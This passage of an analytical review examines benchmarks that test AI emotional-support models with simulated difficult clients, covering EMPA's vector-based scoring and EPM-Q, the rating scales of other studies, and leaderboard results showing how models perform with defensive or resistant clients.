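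AnnaAgent, a simulator that gives the client a random emotion at each turn, scored only 1.95 for realism. The counsellor-based simulator may have a similar weakness, since its emotion controller also relies partly on chance. The comparison is only suggestive, because that controller has to connect each change to the conversation.

Four certified counsellors did all the human work in the project, including the annotation and the final evaluation, so the people who rated ResistClient's realism had also shaped it with their opinions. Ratings from counsellors outside the project, with real transcripts mixed in among the simulated ones, would be much stronger evidence. The researchers also caution that clients in other cultures may resist in different ways.

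### EMPA's client, director and judge

The client in EMPA is a language model with a persona card and has no special training to counter cooperative bias. The card can give the client a high empathy threshold, but much of the control over the client comes from other models in the test.

EMPA uses separate models as the client, judge and director. The client talks to the support model, the judge rates the support model's replies, and the director decides how the conversation should develop but never speaks in it. In *Echo-N1*, Zhang and colleagues explain that they separated these jobs to prevent collusion. If one model both played the client and scored the replies, its scores could influence the client's reactions, or the reverse. The client model is therefore given details of the client's situation but not the scoring criteria.

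A conversation runs as follows:

1. The client writes a message, based on its card, its memories, the conversation so far and any guidance from the director.
2. The support model replies.
3. After a set number of exchanges, which can be as few as one, the judge looks for progress and setbacks in the latest replies and backs each rating with a quotation. The program uses the ratings to update the client's deficit.
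4. The program ends the conversation if the support model has met the conditions for success or failure.
5. If not, the director either stops the conversation or gives the client new guidance, and the cycle repeats until the turn limit.

The director has a fixed set of actions. It can release a memory the client has been holding back, change the client's strategy, alter the pace or end the conversation. Zhang and colleagues log each action, so they can trace why a client suddenly changed direction.

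Lin Xiaoyue, the exam candidate, shows how this could work. Her card includes the night she told her parents about resigning. She talked excitedly about becoming a reporter, and they answered by talking about job security and how hard the exam was. If the support model's replies began to show some understanding of her, the director could release this memory to give the model something deeper to respond to. If the model kept replying with slogans, the director could tell her to become more defensive.

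This makes the client less predictable than one following fixed instructions, so the support model may need to adapt. It also makes comparisons less controlled, because the director sees the current scores and responds to how each conversation is going. Two support models may start with the same Lin, but one may soon face a more difficult client than the other. Some of this variation is realistic, since people become more guarded after a bad reply, but some of the difference between the models' scores could come from the director's choices.

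The separation between client and judge is also incomplete. Lin's card describes what she hopes to hear and what would irritate her, and the judge is given the same card when it rates the replies. Both models therefore work from the same description of a good answer, even though the client is never given the scoring criteria. The scores can also reach the client indirectly, because the director receives them before instructing the client how to behave.

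There is little evidence that these clients behave like real people. In a small pilot, Zhang and colleagues asked people to study a persona card, stay in character and judge whether each reply would make them feel understood. The participants disagreed substantially. They found it hard to imagine being an elite climber, someone with a rare disease or someone with profound self-loathing, and tended to fall back on stereotypes.

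Zhang and colleagues concluded that such ratings were too unstable to use as the correct answers for their test. This is reasonable, but it also casts doubt on the simulated client's realism. If people can't reliably work out from a card how Lin would react, there is little reason to assume that a language model can. Recruiting people whose lives resemble the cards would be the obvious check, but the researchers think this would rarely be practical on the scale required.

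## Scoring a conversation on cognitive, affective and proactive needs

EMPA keeps a running total of what the client still needs as the support model replies. It treats the conversation as movement through a space with three dimensions, one each for cognitive, affective and proactive needs. *EMPA* calls this method the Empathy Potential Model, and Zhang and colleagues called it the Empathy Physics Model in *Echo-N1*. In the physics metaphor, distress is resistance, a reply is a force, and a force in a useful direction does work.

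### The client's state and the ideal direction

Suppose the woman who can't bring herself to visit her father has a brother who hasn't visited either. He tells a support model, "My sister keeps on at me about it, but Dad doesn't know who I am. What's the point?" The judge uses his card to set his cognitive deficit at 10, his affective deficit at 25 and his proactive deficit at 15. The affective deficit is the largest because he suppresses his feelings and needs comfort most.

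His state is then (−10, −25, −15), in the order cognitive, affective, proactive. Its length is √(10² + 25² + 15²), or about 30.8. A state of zero would mean he had no unmet needs left.

The ideal direction points from his state straight to zero. The program finds it by reversing the signs and dividing by the length:

ideal direction = (10, 25, 15) / 30.8 ≈ (0.32, 0.81, 0.49)

These numbers set how much one point of progress on each need counts. For him, a point of affective progress counts two and a half times as much as a point of cognitive progress. Zhang and colleagues want the score to depend on whether a reply addresses the client's main needs, so that a model can't raise it just by writing more or sounding more emotional.

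### How the judge rates a reply

For each need, the judge separately rates progress from 0 to 2 and regress from 0 to −2, so one reply can earn both credit and a penalty on the same need. The judge also quotes a passage from the reply and explains why it fits the definition for this client. A fixed key then converts the ratings into points.

| Need | Progress 1 | Progress 2 | Regress −1 | Regress −2 |
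|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cognitive | Accurately clarifies the client's view | Offers a new perspective that changes how the client sees the problem | Ignores the client's main point or covers a lack of understanding with rhetoric | Seriously misreads the client or denies their experience |
| Affective | Validates feelings the client has expressed | Recognises a deeper feeling the client has not expressed | Has the wrong tone or uses formulaic empathy | Blames the client for their feelings or keeps repeating formulas |
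| Proactive | Affirms the value of what the client has done, perhaps with concrete advice | Changes the client's motivation or removes a psychological barrier | Lectures or gives empty encouragement | Denies the client's core values or implies that their efforts are pointless |
| Points | +1 | +3 | −2 | −4 cognitive, −5 affective or proactive |

In *Echo-N1* by Zhang and colleagues, the judge only finds evidence and matches it to a definition, and fixed rules then calculate the score. They explain that they chose this method because language models are unstable when they score freely.

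Level 2 progress earns three times as many points as level 1 because it requires an insight that changes how the client thinks or feels, while Zhang and colleagues expect level 1 progress from any capable model. Regress loses more points than the same level of progress earns because a bad reply damages the trust that later replies depend on. Severe regress loses fewer points on the cognitive need because a client can correct a misunderstanding in the next message, whereas being blamed for one's feelings is harder to put right.

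These are sensible reasons for making the points uneven, but they don't establish the exact values. No data on how people recover from bad replies show that blame should cancel five ordinary acts of validation rather than three or ten.

### What one reply is worth

A reply's effective work is the projection of its points onto the ideal direction. For the brother, the program multiplies the points on each need by that need's value and adds the results:

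effective work = 0.32 × cognitive + 0.81 × affective + 0.49 × proactive

This equals the length of the reply's three-number score multiplied by cos θ, where θ is the angle between that score and the ideal direction. The reply's alignment is cos θ, which is 1 if the reply meets his needs in exact proportion to his deficits, 0 if it does nothing for them overall, and −1 if it works directly against them.

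Suppose the support model could answer him in three ways:

- **Comfort:** "Maybe it feels as if you've already lost him, and every visit would mean losing him again." This recognises grief he hasn't mentioned.
- **Cool analysis:** "You're assuming that a visit only counts if he recognises you. A familiar voice may calm him even if he can't place it, so your going would matter." This gives him a new way to see the problem and some reason to act, but passes over his feelings.
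- **Rebuke:** "You're staying away because it upsets you. Stop feeling sorry for yourself." This identifies why he stays away, but blames him for it.

| Reply | Levels (cognitive, affective, proactive) | Points from the key | Effective work | Alignment | Work if levels were points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comfort | 0, 2, 0 | 0, 3, 0 | 2.43 | 0.81 | 1.62 |
| Cool analysis | 2, −1, 1 | 3, −2, 1 | −0.16 | −0.04 | 0.32 |
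| Rebuke | 1, −2, 0 | 1, −5, 0 | −3.73 | −0.73 | −1.30 |

The last column is there because *EMPA* is inconsistent about the scale. Its scoring key gives the uneven points, but its formulas for the final score use a range of −2 to 2 for a reply's score on each need, as if the levels were the points. On that scale, no reply could do more than 3.46 units of work. But in one of their checks on the score, Zhang and colleagues report replies that did up to 5.19 units. A perfectly aligned reply with +3 on every need would do almost exactly that much, so the program probably uses the points in the key.

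The difference matters most for the analytical reply, which scores as mildly helpful on the simpler scale and slightly harmful under the key. Whether EMPA scores an insightful but cold reply as helpful or harmful can therefore depend on how large a penalty the designers set for a cold tone.

The judge's instructions also lower scores. They describe negative ratings as normal, because language models tend to score generously. They also require a penalty on all three needs for performative empathy, meaning replies with little substance and a lot of metaphor, literary flourish or descriptions of gestures. For the brother, three penalties at level −1 would subtract 3.24 units. If the judge found the comforting reply too ornate, it would count as harmful despite its 2.43 units.

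### How the ideal direction changes

After each rating, the program adds the reply's points to the client's state and recalculates the ideal direction. Suppose five replies each uncover another feeling that the brother hadn't expressed. His affective deficit falls from 25 to 10, and his state becomes (−10, −10, −15), with a length of 20.6.

The ideal direction is now about (0.49, 0.49, 0.73). Another equally good comforting reply would score 1.46 units, down from 2.43. A reply that removed a psychological barrier to visiting would score 2.18, up from 1.46. His largest remaining need is for help with taking action, so a model now scores higher if it changes its approach.

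This lets the test distinguish between a model that comforts someone and then helps them move on, and one that only ever comforts.

But the same arithmetic can make good comfort count as harm. After nine such replies, the brother's affective score would be +2, and a tenth would earn −0.33 because it would move that score further above zero. He may well need something else by then, but treating two points too much comfort as equivalent to two points too little is odd.

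### When a conversation counts as a success

A conversation succeeds if the model has done enough total work and has also either brought the client close to zero or kept its average alignment high:

success = (total work > a) and (final length < b or average alignment > c)

*EMPA* does not give the values of the thresholds a, b and c.

Zhang and colleagues say the work requirement excludes conversations in which the client ends up near zero by chance or with little effort from the model. Their formulas already make such conversations nearly impossible. The state changes only when the program adds a reply's points, and the total work is always at least as large as the fall in the state's length, because work measures movement along the direct line to zero and any sideways movement leaves the client further from zero than the work alone would suggest.

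To bring the brother within 3 units of zero, for example, a model must do at least 27.8 units of work. So the work requirement matters only for conversations that qualify through alignment, unless its threshold is close to the client's initial length or higher.

Zhang and colleagues allow success through alignment because some clients have deep trauma or resist very strongly. They want to reward a model that keeps addressing the right needs even if one conversation can't bring such a client near zero. This fairly describes good support after a bereavement, where nobody would expect the grief to be gone by the end of a chat.

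The drawback is that a conversation can count as a success without bringing much relief. The five comforting replies to the brother do 10.7 units of work with an average alignment of 0.71, but two-thirds of his deficit remains. With thresholds of 10 for work and 0.7 for alignment, that conversation would count as a success. Reporting such cases separately, as good companionship without resolution, would be more informative.

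The problem may be rare in practice. The codes in *Echo-N1*'s case-by-case results suggest that every successful conversation ended with the client near zero, and that none qualified through alignment alone.

A final state near zero is also weaker evidence of relief than it seems. The judge can read the client's messages but has to quote the support model's reply as evidence. So the judge lowers the deficit when it decides that a reply should have helped this client, even if the client has said nothing to suggest it did.

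### The nine parts of EPM-Q

Whether a conversation succeeds or fails is a crude measure, so Zhang and colleagues also calculate EPM-Q, a composite score of nine sub-metrics. The last column shows how the five comforting replies to the brother would score under the published formulas.

| Group | Sub-metric | What it measures | How it becomes a score | Brother |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome | Relative distance improvement | Fall in the state's length, as a share of the initial length | Length doubled = 0, no change = 50, deficit removed = 100 | 66.6 |
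| Outcome | Total effective work | Work done by all replies | Percentage of the initial length, with no upper limit | 34.6 |
| Outcome | Total net score | All points, whatever their direction | Percentage of 1.2 times the initial length, with no upper limit | 40.6 |
| Efficiency | Empathy density | Total work divided by the number of turns | Percentage of 3.46 | 61.6 |
| Efficiency | Average effective projection | Average work per turn | Percentage of 3.46 | 61.6 |
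| Efficiency | Path tortuosity | Length of the route taken, divided by the direct distance from start to end | 1 = 100, 3 or more = 0 | 100 |
| Stability | Positive energy ratio | Share of turns that do positive work | Percentage | 100 |
| Stability | Average alignment | Mean cosine | −1 = 0, 1 = 100 | 85.6 |
| Stability | Penalty rate | Average penalty per turn | 0 = 100, 3 or more = 0 | 100 |

The program averages each sub-metric over all the test cases, then averages the three sub-metrics in each group and combines the groups:

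EPM-Q = 0.4 × outcome + 0.2 × efficiency + 0.4 × stability

The brother's conversation has group scores of 47.3, 74.4 and 95.2, so its EPM-Q is about 72. More than half of this comes from stability, so a model can score fairly high for a smooth, harmless conversation that removes only a third of the client's deficit.

Dividing by the initial length prevents an unfair advantage for models on easier cases. Empathy density is meant to stop a model from inflating its total work by prolonging the conversation, because extra turns with weak replies lower the average.

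In *Echo-N1*, Zhang and colleagues describe a score of 100 as exactly meeting a scientific benchmark, but 100 doesn't mean the same thing in every formula. If a model took the brother's deficits straight to zero, he would contribute 100 for distance improvement and 100 for total work, but 135 for total net score. A client with only one kind of deficit would contribute only 83 for net score. The difference comes from the constant 1.2, which stands for a typical ratio of the sum of a client's deficits to the length of the deficit vector, whereas the brother's ratio is 1.62.

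The efficiency group has problems too, because empathy density and average effective projection are the same quantity by their published definitions. Zhang and colleagues report slightly different values for them, but the gap is always less than a tenth, so one measurement effectively makes up two-thirds of the efficiency score.

Path tortuosity, the remaining third, is high for any straight path, even one that leads away from zero. The 32-billion-parameter base model that failed all 30 cases scored 77.7 on it, while the far more successful DeepSeek V3 scored 58.6.

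Low EPM-Q scores can also be misread, because a model that has no effect on the client would still score above zero. If its replies earned no points and no penalties, it would score 50 for leaving the client's distance unchanged and 100 for penalty rate. It would also score 50 for average alignment if the program treated that average as zero. Its EPM-Q would be at least 27, so a model that scores well below this has probably made clients worse off in the judge's view.

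### Are the weights justified?

Zhang and colleagues give outcome and stability the most weight because they consider real improvement and avoiding further harm the foundations of good support. They give efficiency half that weight because deep problems rarely resolve in a few turns, and pressure to be quick could encourage preachy replies and hasty fixes.

They also argue in the same paper against using a single set of weights. In a crisis, they would give stability an extremely high weight. For long-term companionship, they would emphasise outcome and tolerate an indirect route, and for task-focused counselling, they would emphasise efficiency. This is convincing, but both papers still rank models with the 40/20/40 weights.

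The choice of weights can change the order of models with similar scores. Gemini 2.5 Pro beats Qwen 3 235B on EPM-Q by 90.7 to 89.6, but with equal weights for the three groups, Qwen would lead by 88.3 to 87.2. A gap of one or two points is therefore a poor reason to choose one model over another, and the three group scores are more informative than the total.

### Are the needs really independent?

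EMPA treats the three needs as perpendicular axes, so progress on one does not directly affect the others. Zhang and colleagues do this so that a change in one need does not hide a change in another. The final state then shows which needs the model has neglected.

It is less plausible as a description of people. The brother might feel comforted because someone had finally understood why he stays away, and that comfort might make him able to visit. The judge can credit one reply on several needs, but the formulas don't account for comfort in one turn making encouragement more effective in the next.

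Zhang and colleagues seem to accept that such effects exist, since they say that hidden emotions multiply difficulty. Yet their key for the initial deficit adds at most 12 points for hidden emotions. If hidden emotions block other kinds of help, progress on the affective need should make later progress on the other needs easier, and the model would need an extra term for this.

Adding the needs together also lets a gain on one offset harm to another. For the brother, a reply with +3 on the cognitive and proactive needs but −2 on the affective need would score about 0.8 units, so it would count as progress even though it was cold towards a man who mostly needs comfort.

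### Is zero the right goal?

Zhang and colleagues call zero an idealised equilibrium and say they use it only as a geometric baseline. But zero also determines the ideal direction, the distance improvement and one route to success, so it works as the goal of the conversation.

Having no unmet needs is a reasonable goal for someone upset about a bad day at work. But some sadness about his father is appropriate for the brother, and a good conversation might make him sadder for a while because he has stopped avoiding the subject. The judge could still score that conversation highly for recognising his grief, and his state would then show less need for comfort just as he had begun to feel the loss.

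His needs could also change for reasons unrelated to the quality of the replies. For example, he might mention halfway through that his father has had a fall. Under the formulas, this news wouldn't increase any of his deficits, because only the points for the support model's replies can change his state. The judge could consider the news when rating the next reply, but the ideal direction would still reflect what he needed before he mentioned it.

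### Rating the whole conversation

A simpler method is to rate the conversation on a set of scales once it is over. Ye and colleagues have a judge model take the simulated client's point of view, with access to the client's profile and inner state, and give ten marks from 1 to 5. The scales fall into five groups:

- affective understanding: empathy
- personalisation and adaptation: appropriateness of replies, and adaptive strategies
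- goal achievement: problem resolution and mood improvement
- believability: human-likeness and engagement
- conversational quality and safety: redundancy (where a high mark means little repetition), consistency and safety

Each mark has a short definition. For mood improvement, 1 means the client feels significantly worse, 3 means the conversation went smoothly but didn't lift the client's mood, and 5 means the client is clearly relieved. Mood improvement and engagement depend on how the client reacted, which EMPA's points do not measure directly.

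The overall score is a plain average, which gives a lot of weight to good conversational manners. Suppose a model scores 5 for human-likeness, redundancy, consistency and safety, but only 2 on the other six scales because it barely helps. Its average would be 3.2, just above the midpoint, and only the separate scores would reveal the problem.

Yang and colleagues found that these ten scales missed some of the models' failures with difficult clients. They asked the eight counsellors who had used the scales whether any of the models' behaviour had been hard to fit into the existing categories. The counsellors described models that identified only surface emotions, gave advice too early, agreed too readily or relied on stock phrases. The researchers kept the ten scales, renamed two and added four more.

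| Added scale | A mark of 1 | A mark of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Deep emotional understanding | Takes the client's words literally or responds only to surface emotion | Recognises complex or unstated feelings and helps the client express them |
| Guided exploration | Goes straight to conclusions, advice or generic comfort | Moves at the client's pace from events towards feelings, needs or possible actions, without interrogating |
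| Balanced emotional support | Takes the client's side unconditionally and reinforces one-sided judgements | Makes the client feel supported and more open in how they see themselves and others |
| Authentic and grounded support | Repeats templates that have almost no connection to what the client said | Gives sincere support based on the details of the client's situation |

These additions matter because a guarded client tells a model little. When the brother says "What's the point?", a model might give a good answer about the benefits of visiting but miss the grief behind the question. The scale for deep emotional understanding shows this failure, but a general helpfulness mark might not.

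The fourteen scales overlap, so their marks are not independent findings. A stock phrase, for example, could lower the marks for redundancy, personalisation, empathy and grounded support at once. In the tests with difficult clients, the average marks for deep emotional understanding and for authentic and grounded support differed by no more than about 0.4 for each of the 17 systems.

### What each method would miss

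EMPA's biggest gap is probably that it doesn't clearly penalize excessive agreement. Suppose the brother says that his sister visits only to make him look bad, and the model replies, "She's using your father to punish you, and you're right to keep your distance." He might feel completely understood. EMPA describes level 1 cognitive progress as the feeling "Yes, that's exactly what I mean!", and none of its definitions of regress clearly covers agreement with an unfair accusation. The same reply would score very low on the scale for balanced support.

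EMPA could also undervalue good questions. "What were your Sundays with him like, before he got ill?" might be the best thing to ask a guarded client, but it offers no new perspective and doesn't validate a feeling. The judge would probably give it no points, which would lower the model's empathy density. The model would get credit only if it later used the answer well, whereas the scale for guided exploration gives credit for the question itself.

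Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their numbers can't measure everything, including whether the language sounds natural, so *Echo-N1* adds a separate evaluation in which a panel of four language models rates natural language, emotional rhythm and the depth of the whole conversation. The combined score gives EPM 60% of the weight and the panel 40%, although the accompanying text describes the weights as equal. *EMPA* uses EPM-Q alone.

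The rating scales are worse than EMPA at showing when a conversation went wrong. A model could get a 3 for empathy by being mediocre throughout, or by beginning with a rebuke and then recovering. EMPA's record would show the early setback, the reply that caused it and how many turns the recovery took, which is much more useful to a developer who wants to fix the model.

The methods also score practical advice differently. Suppose the model tells the brother to go on Sunday at two, stay for ten minutes and take the photo album. For problem resolution, Ye and colleagues reserve the top mark for concrete, actionable help, so this advice could score well if it suited him. In EMPA, even advice that comes with affirmation earns only one point on the proactive need unless it changes his motivation or removes what is stopping him. EMPA's rule is better for someone who already knows what to do but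 can't face it, though it is too strict for someone who just needs a plan.

The safety scale scores whether a model is respectful, avoids pressure and leaves the client free to decide. It doesn't test whether the model notices danger, so a polite model that missed a hint of suicide could still get a 5.

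## How models perform when cases become harder

Zhang and colleagues published the EMPA leaderboard in March 2026. It covers 16 models, each tested on the same 30 cases. The group scores below are averages of the published sub-metrics. Outcome and efficiency scores can exceed 100.

| Model | Outcome | Efficiency | Stability | EPM-Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.6 Opus | 113 | 121 | 94 | 107.2 |
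| Gemini 3 Pro | 104 | 104 | 94 | 99.8 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 102 | 97 | 93 | 97.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 102 | 70 | 90 | 90.7 |
| Qwen3 235B | 102 | 82 | 82 | 89.6 |
| Seed 2.0 | 104 | 60 | 85 | 87.6 |
| Kimi K2 | 99 | 70 | 81 | 86.2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 101 | 60 | 82 | 85.1 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 94 | 57 | 73 | 78.4 |
| Seed 1.6 | 42 | 21 | 56 | 43.1 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 38 | 13 | 52 | 38.5 |
| GPT-4o | 31 | 23 | 41 | 33.7 |
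| Doubao 1.5 | 27 | 19 | 38 | 30.2 |
| Qwen3 32B | 4 | 26 | 20 | 14.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1 | 28 | 21 | 14.3 |
| Qwen3 8B | 1 | 28 | 16 | 12.2 |

The widest gap between adjacent models is the 35 points between DeepSeek V3 and Seed 1.6. The nine models above it removed most of the average client's deficit. The seven below it each scored under 50 for distance improvement, where 50 means no change, so they left the average client worse off than at the start. GPT-4o scored 18.7, which means its average client's deficit grew by more than 60%. Zhang and colleagues call Llama 3.1 8B the only model with a negative effect, but by their own formula seven models had one.

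They also see a break between the top three models and the next six. It appears in efficiency, where the top three scored 97 or more and the next six scored between 57 and 82. The total scores hardly show it, because the gap between third and fourth place (6.9 points) is smaller than the gap between first and second (7.4). GPT-5.2 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Pro are level on outcome.

The middle-ranked models helped clients nearly as much as the top-ranked ones but took more turns. For a client of average difficulty, dividing total work by work per turn gives roughly 8 turns with Claude 4.6 Opus and 15 with Seed 2.0. Someone who mainly wants company might not mind the extra turns.

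### Harder cases, one need at a time

EMPA has ten cases for each dominant need, so splitting them into routine and challenging leaves about five in each group. If a model scored 100 with four clients and 20 with the fifth, that one conversation would lower its average by 16 points. Most of the differences below are about this size, so they are better treated as possibilities to investigate than as established results.

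The top three models scored above 100 on both routine and challenging affective cases. Seed 2.0 and Kimi K2 scored about 15 to 25 points lower on the challenging ones. Zhang and colleagues conclude that middle-ranked models have learned standard comforting but can't adjust it when a client's emotions are very intense. They think these models push the client towards action before she feels understood, which makes her resist.

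This is plausible, but a challenging case in EMPA is as likely to involve hidden feelings as strong ones, because hidden feelings add more points to the deficit. The models may have missed what the client was hiding.

The explanation also conflicts with another in the same paper, that Seed 2.0 falls back on low-risk soothing and never moves on. A model could rush one client and stall with another, but the two faults need opposite remedies. EMPA's turn-by-turn records could help show whether rushing is the problem. If it is, the penalties should cluster around proactive attempts made while the client's largest deficit was still affective.

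GPT-5.2 Pro and Qwen3 235B scored higher on challenging cognitive cases than on routine ones. Zhang and colleagues suggest that training on people's preferences has taught these models to write elaborate replies, which suit complicated problems but are too much for simple ones. Asking the models for shorter replies in the routine cases would be an easy way to test this explanation.

The scoring could also contribute. A client with small deficits soon has some needs fully met, and further good replies on those needs count against the model. Larger deficits leave more room for good replies. But the scoring would affect every model, so it can't fully explain why these two stood out.

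Performance fell most sharply on proactive cases. Gemini 2.5 Pro, fourth overall, declined markedly on the challenging ones, and the performance of models ranked ninth and below collapsed. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the models' lack of strategic timing and persuasion, skills they say current training doesn't develop enough.

The proactive cases may also just be harder, since they include four of the five extreme ones, and proactive support is scored strictly. If experienced counsellors also did badly in the support model's place, that would suggest the test itself was limiting the scores.

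### Defensive clients

Zhang and colleagues also compared receptive clients with defensive ones. On affective cases with defensive clients, Claude 4.6 Opus stayed above 105, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 Pro stayed above 95, and every other model scored below 90. Seed 2.0 and Kimi K2 lost more than 20 points, their worst result for any type of client.

Models scored lowest in proactive cases with defensive clients. Zhang and colleagues describe the bottom five models as approaching "zero or negative territory", although the published formulas can't produce a negative EPM-Q.

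These results add little independent support to the findings on challenging cases, because the two groups of clients are nearly the same.

Scores fell least on cognitive cases. Seed 1.6, for example, largely failed with defensive clients who needed comfort or help to act, but still made some progress with those who needed understanding. Zhang and colleagues suggest that guarded people may be easier to reach through their thinking than through their feelings. With the brother who sees no point in visiting his father, a model might first discuss what he thinks a visit is for and leave his grief until later.

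The comparison is weak evidence for this, though many counsellors would probably find it sensible. None of the five extreme cases has a dominant cognitive need, so the defensive clients who do may have been easier to begin with. A better test would use the same defensive client twice, with one supporter starting from his reasoning and the other from his feelings.

Results also varied by topic. The models differed most on cases about values and beliefs, where even the top three had weak results. The top nine differed least on cases about physical and mental health, perhaps because their training data covered health more fully. These findings are also tentative because each topic had only five cases.

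### Two ways to fail

Zhang and colleagues distinguish two kinds of failure. In an explicit failure, the model's replies are so harmful or badly judged that the program ends the conversation. In a stagnation failure, the model does little harm but runs out of turns before it meets the client's needs.

The Llama models mostly failed explicitly. Llama 3.1 8B's penalty score amounts to about 2.5 points lost per turn, compared with 0.03 for Claude 4.6 Opus. However, the judge also counts flowery, empty replies as harmful, so a model that overuses metaphors could fail explicitly without being cruel or dangerous.

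Seed 2.0 is the main example of stagnation. Suppose the brother says that his father no longer knows him, and the model replies that this must be very painful. When he says he feels guilty, it replies that guilt is natural, and when he says he doesn't know what to do, it replies that not knowing is hard. These replies wouldn't hurt him, but after fifteen of them he would be no closer to a visit.

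The sub-metrics fit this account. Claude 4.6 Opus brought clients almost exactly to zero with a total net score of 122, so meeting every need takes about that many points. Seed 2.0 scored 134, the highest of any model, but left nearly a fifth of the average deficit in place. It must have kept earning points on needs it had already met. Because the totals don't show which needs these were, they are consistent with endless validation but don't prove it.

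Zhang and colleagues attribute stagnation to safety training, which they think teaches models to avoid failure by not taking any substantial step. They recommend stricter safety training for models that fail explicitly and looser constraints for models that stagnate.

The data don't establish that safety training causes the stagnation. The top three models have also had safety training and don't stagnate, so it can't be the whole explanation. A proper test would compare versions of one model that differ only in their safety training. Loosening safety constraints based on these results would also be risky, because EMPA doesn't measure whether a model notices danger.

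### The same clients, made difficult

Yang and colleagues ran a better-controlled comparison, published in May 2026, with average and difficult versions of the same 50 clients. They tested 17 systems in Chinese: eight large general models, two small general models and seven models trained for support. They prompted the systems to give short, chatty replies of about 28 words. A judge model, Qwen3-Max, marked each conversation from 1 to 5 on the ten general scales.

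The table shows seven of the systems. Each cell gives the score with average clients, then the score with difficult ones. The last column is the unweighted mean of all ten scales.

| System | Empathy | Engagement | Helpfulness | Mood improvement | Safety | All ten scales |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 5.00 → 3.12 | 4.94 → 1.82 | 4.82 → 2.02 | 4.88 → 1.52 | 4.98 → 4.06 | 4.96 → 3.06 |
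| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 4.92 → 2.88 | 4.88 → 1.68 | 4.34 → 1.94 | 4.76 → 1.54 | 4.92 → 4.24 | 4.83 → 2.88 |
| Claude 4.6 Sonnet | 5.00 → 2.76 | 5.00 → 1.70 | 4.54 → 1.82 | 4.98 → 1.38 | 5.00 → 4.08 | 4.94 → 2.76 |
| GPT-4o | 4.28 → 2.06 | 3.60 → 1.20 | 2.98 → 1.44 | 3.42 → 1.08 | 4.90 → 3.50 | 3.87 → 2.11 |
| Qwen3-8B | 3.72 → 2.08 | 2.84 → 1.24 | 2.38 → 1.46 | 2.52 → 1.12 | 4.48 → 3.54 | 3.19 → 2.05 |
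| SoulChat2.0 | 4.44 → 2.04 | 3.66 → 1.12 | 3.22 → 1.34 | 3.24 → 1.02 | 4.86 → 3.26 | 4.03 → 2.00 |
| PsyChat | 1.96 → 1.62 | 1.26 → 1.12 | 1.56 → 1.22 | 1.10 → 1.06 | 3.12 → 2.98 | 1.90 → 1.81 |

GPT-5.4 did best overall, but with difficult clients its scores fell by 63% for engagement, 58% for helpfulness and 69% for mood improvement. The largest possible fall, from 5 to 1, is 80%. GPT-5.4 still sounded natural with these clients, with its scores for human-likeness and consistency falling by only 16% and 14%.

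GPT-5.4, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Claude 4.6 Sonnet and Qwen-3.6-Plus don't differ significantly on engagement, helpfulness or mood improvement. GPT-5.4 scores significantly higher than the other three on recognising deeper emotions and on giving support based on the client's own situation.

Yang and colleagues' conclusion that large general models are more robust than specialised ones holds for scores with difficult clients, but not for how much scores dropped from average to difficult clients. With difficult clients, all seven specialised models averaged 2.0 or less, while every large general model except GPT-4o averaged at least 2.3. But DeepSeek-V3.2, a large general model, lost 2.5 points on average, while the specialised SoulChat2.0 lost 2.0. PsyChat, also specialised, lost almost nothing, but only because it already scored near the bottom with average clients.

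The specialised models' low marks don't show that specialised training makes a model worse, because many of these models are small or fairly old. Qwen3-8B, a small general model, did about as badly as SoulChat2.0 with difficult clients.

Part of the fall in mood improvement is also built into the test, because the simulator sometimes makes the client's mood worse regardless of what the model writes. Ratings of the model's own behaviour are therefore more informative. GPT-5.4's score for adapting its strategy to the client fell from 5.00 to 3.02, and SoulChat2.0's fell from 3.78 to 1.22. These falls are harder to attribute to the simulator, although an unhappy client might still make the judge harsher.

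Yang and colleagues reported scores on their four added scales only for difficult clients, so any drop from routine cases cannot be calculated. GPT-5.4 scored highest on all four, with 3.46 for balanced support, 2.92 for both deep emotional understanding and authentic support, and 2.04 for guided exploration. On the last scale, a 2 means the model asks some questions, but they are mechanical, abrupt or a poor match for the client's state.

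In the published conversations with the man caught between his mother and his wife, GPT-5.4 adapted when he objected to its replies. It began by asking what was wearing him out most, and he asked what use that question was. It agreed that the question was of little use and gave him wording for his conversations with his mother and his wife. When he said that his mother would never accept it, GPT-5.4 suggested that he stop trying to persuade her and state a boundary instead.

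GPT-4o told a man in the same position to talk to each woman separately and listen to her feelings. When he said he listened to them every day and needed something specific, GPT-4o suggested a neutral third party, such as a family counsellor. EmoLLM, one of the specialised models, recommended five quiet minutes of deep breathing. He replied that he didn't have five quiet minutes because his mother might explode and his wife might cry at any moment.

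GPT-4o's and EmoLLM's suggestions would be reasonable for many people, but both models kept offering general advice after the client had explained why it didn't fit.

### The same support models, different simulators

Heo and colleagues tested support models with different client simulators. The models were GPT-5-mini, Llama-3-8B-Instruct and five versions of that Llama model, each fine-tuned on a different collection of support conversations. Each model talked to their Reddit-trained clients and to clients from earlier simulators, with 300 profiles per simulator and a limit of 20 turns. GPT-4o-mini scored the conversations on ten measures, including specific support skills and general conversational ability.

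All seven models scored well on support skills, with small gaps between them, when tested with the cooperative clients of two earlier simulators, ESC-Judge and ESC-Role. Their scores fell sharply and their ranking changed with the Reddit-trained clients. A developer who chose a model by its results with cooperative clients might therefore pick the wrong one for more difficult people.

The models remained fluent in harder cases, but their scores fell most for making suggestions and giving useful information, which depend on learning something about the client. Heo and colleagues read the low-scoring conversations and found two recurring faults. With resistant clients, the models apologised repeatedly instead of offering empathy or ideas. With clients who said little, they kept asking questions rather than trying something else, such as reflecting back what the client had already told them.

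This comparison is less controlled than the one by Yang and colleagues. The earlier simulators used their own kinds of profile, and some used their own sets of cases, so the clients' problems differed as well as their behaviour. The drop therefore reflects both the difficult behaviour and the different clients.

The researchers also used the two psychology students' ratings of 60 conversations with two of the support models to check whether the judge had marked models down just because the clients were unpleasant. For informativeness, the judge's average was 1.5 points lower with the Reddit-trained clients than with ESC-Judge's, and the students' average was 1.9 points lower. The students' average dropped more than the judge's on four of the five support skills.

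This makes a quirk of the judge an unlikely explanation. It doesn't entirely rule out the clients' influence, because the students read the same transcripts and a hostile client could also have affected the marks they gave.

### Severe symptoms and longer conversations

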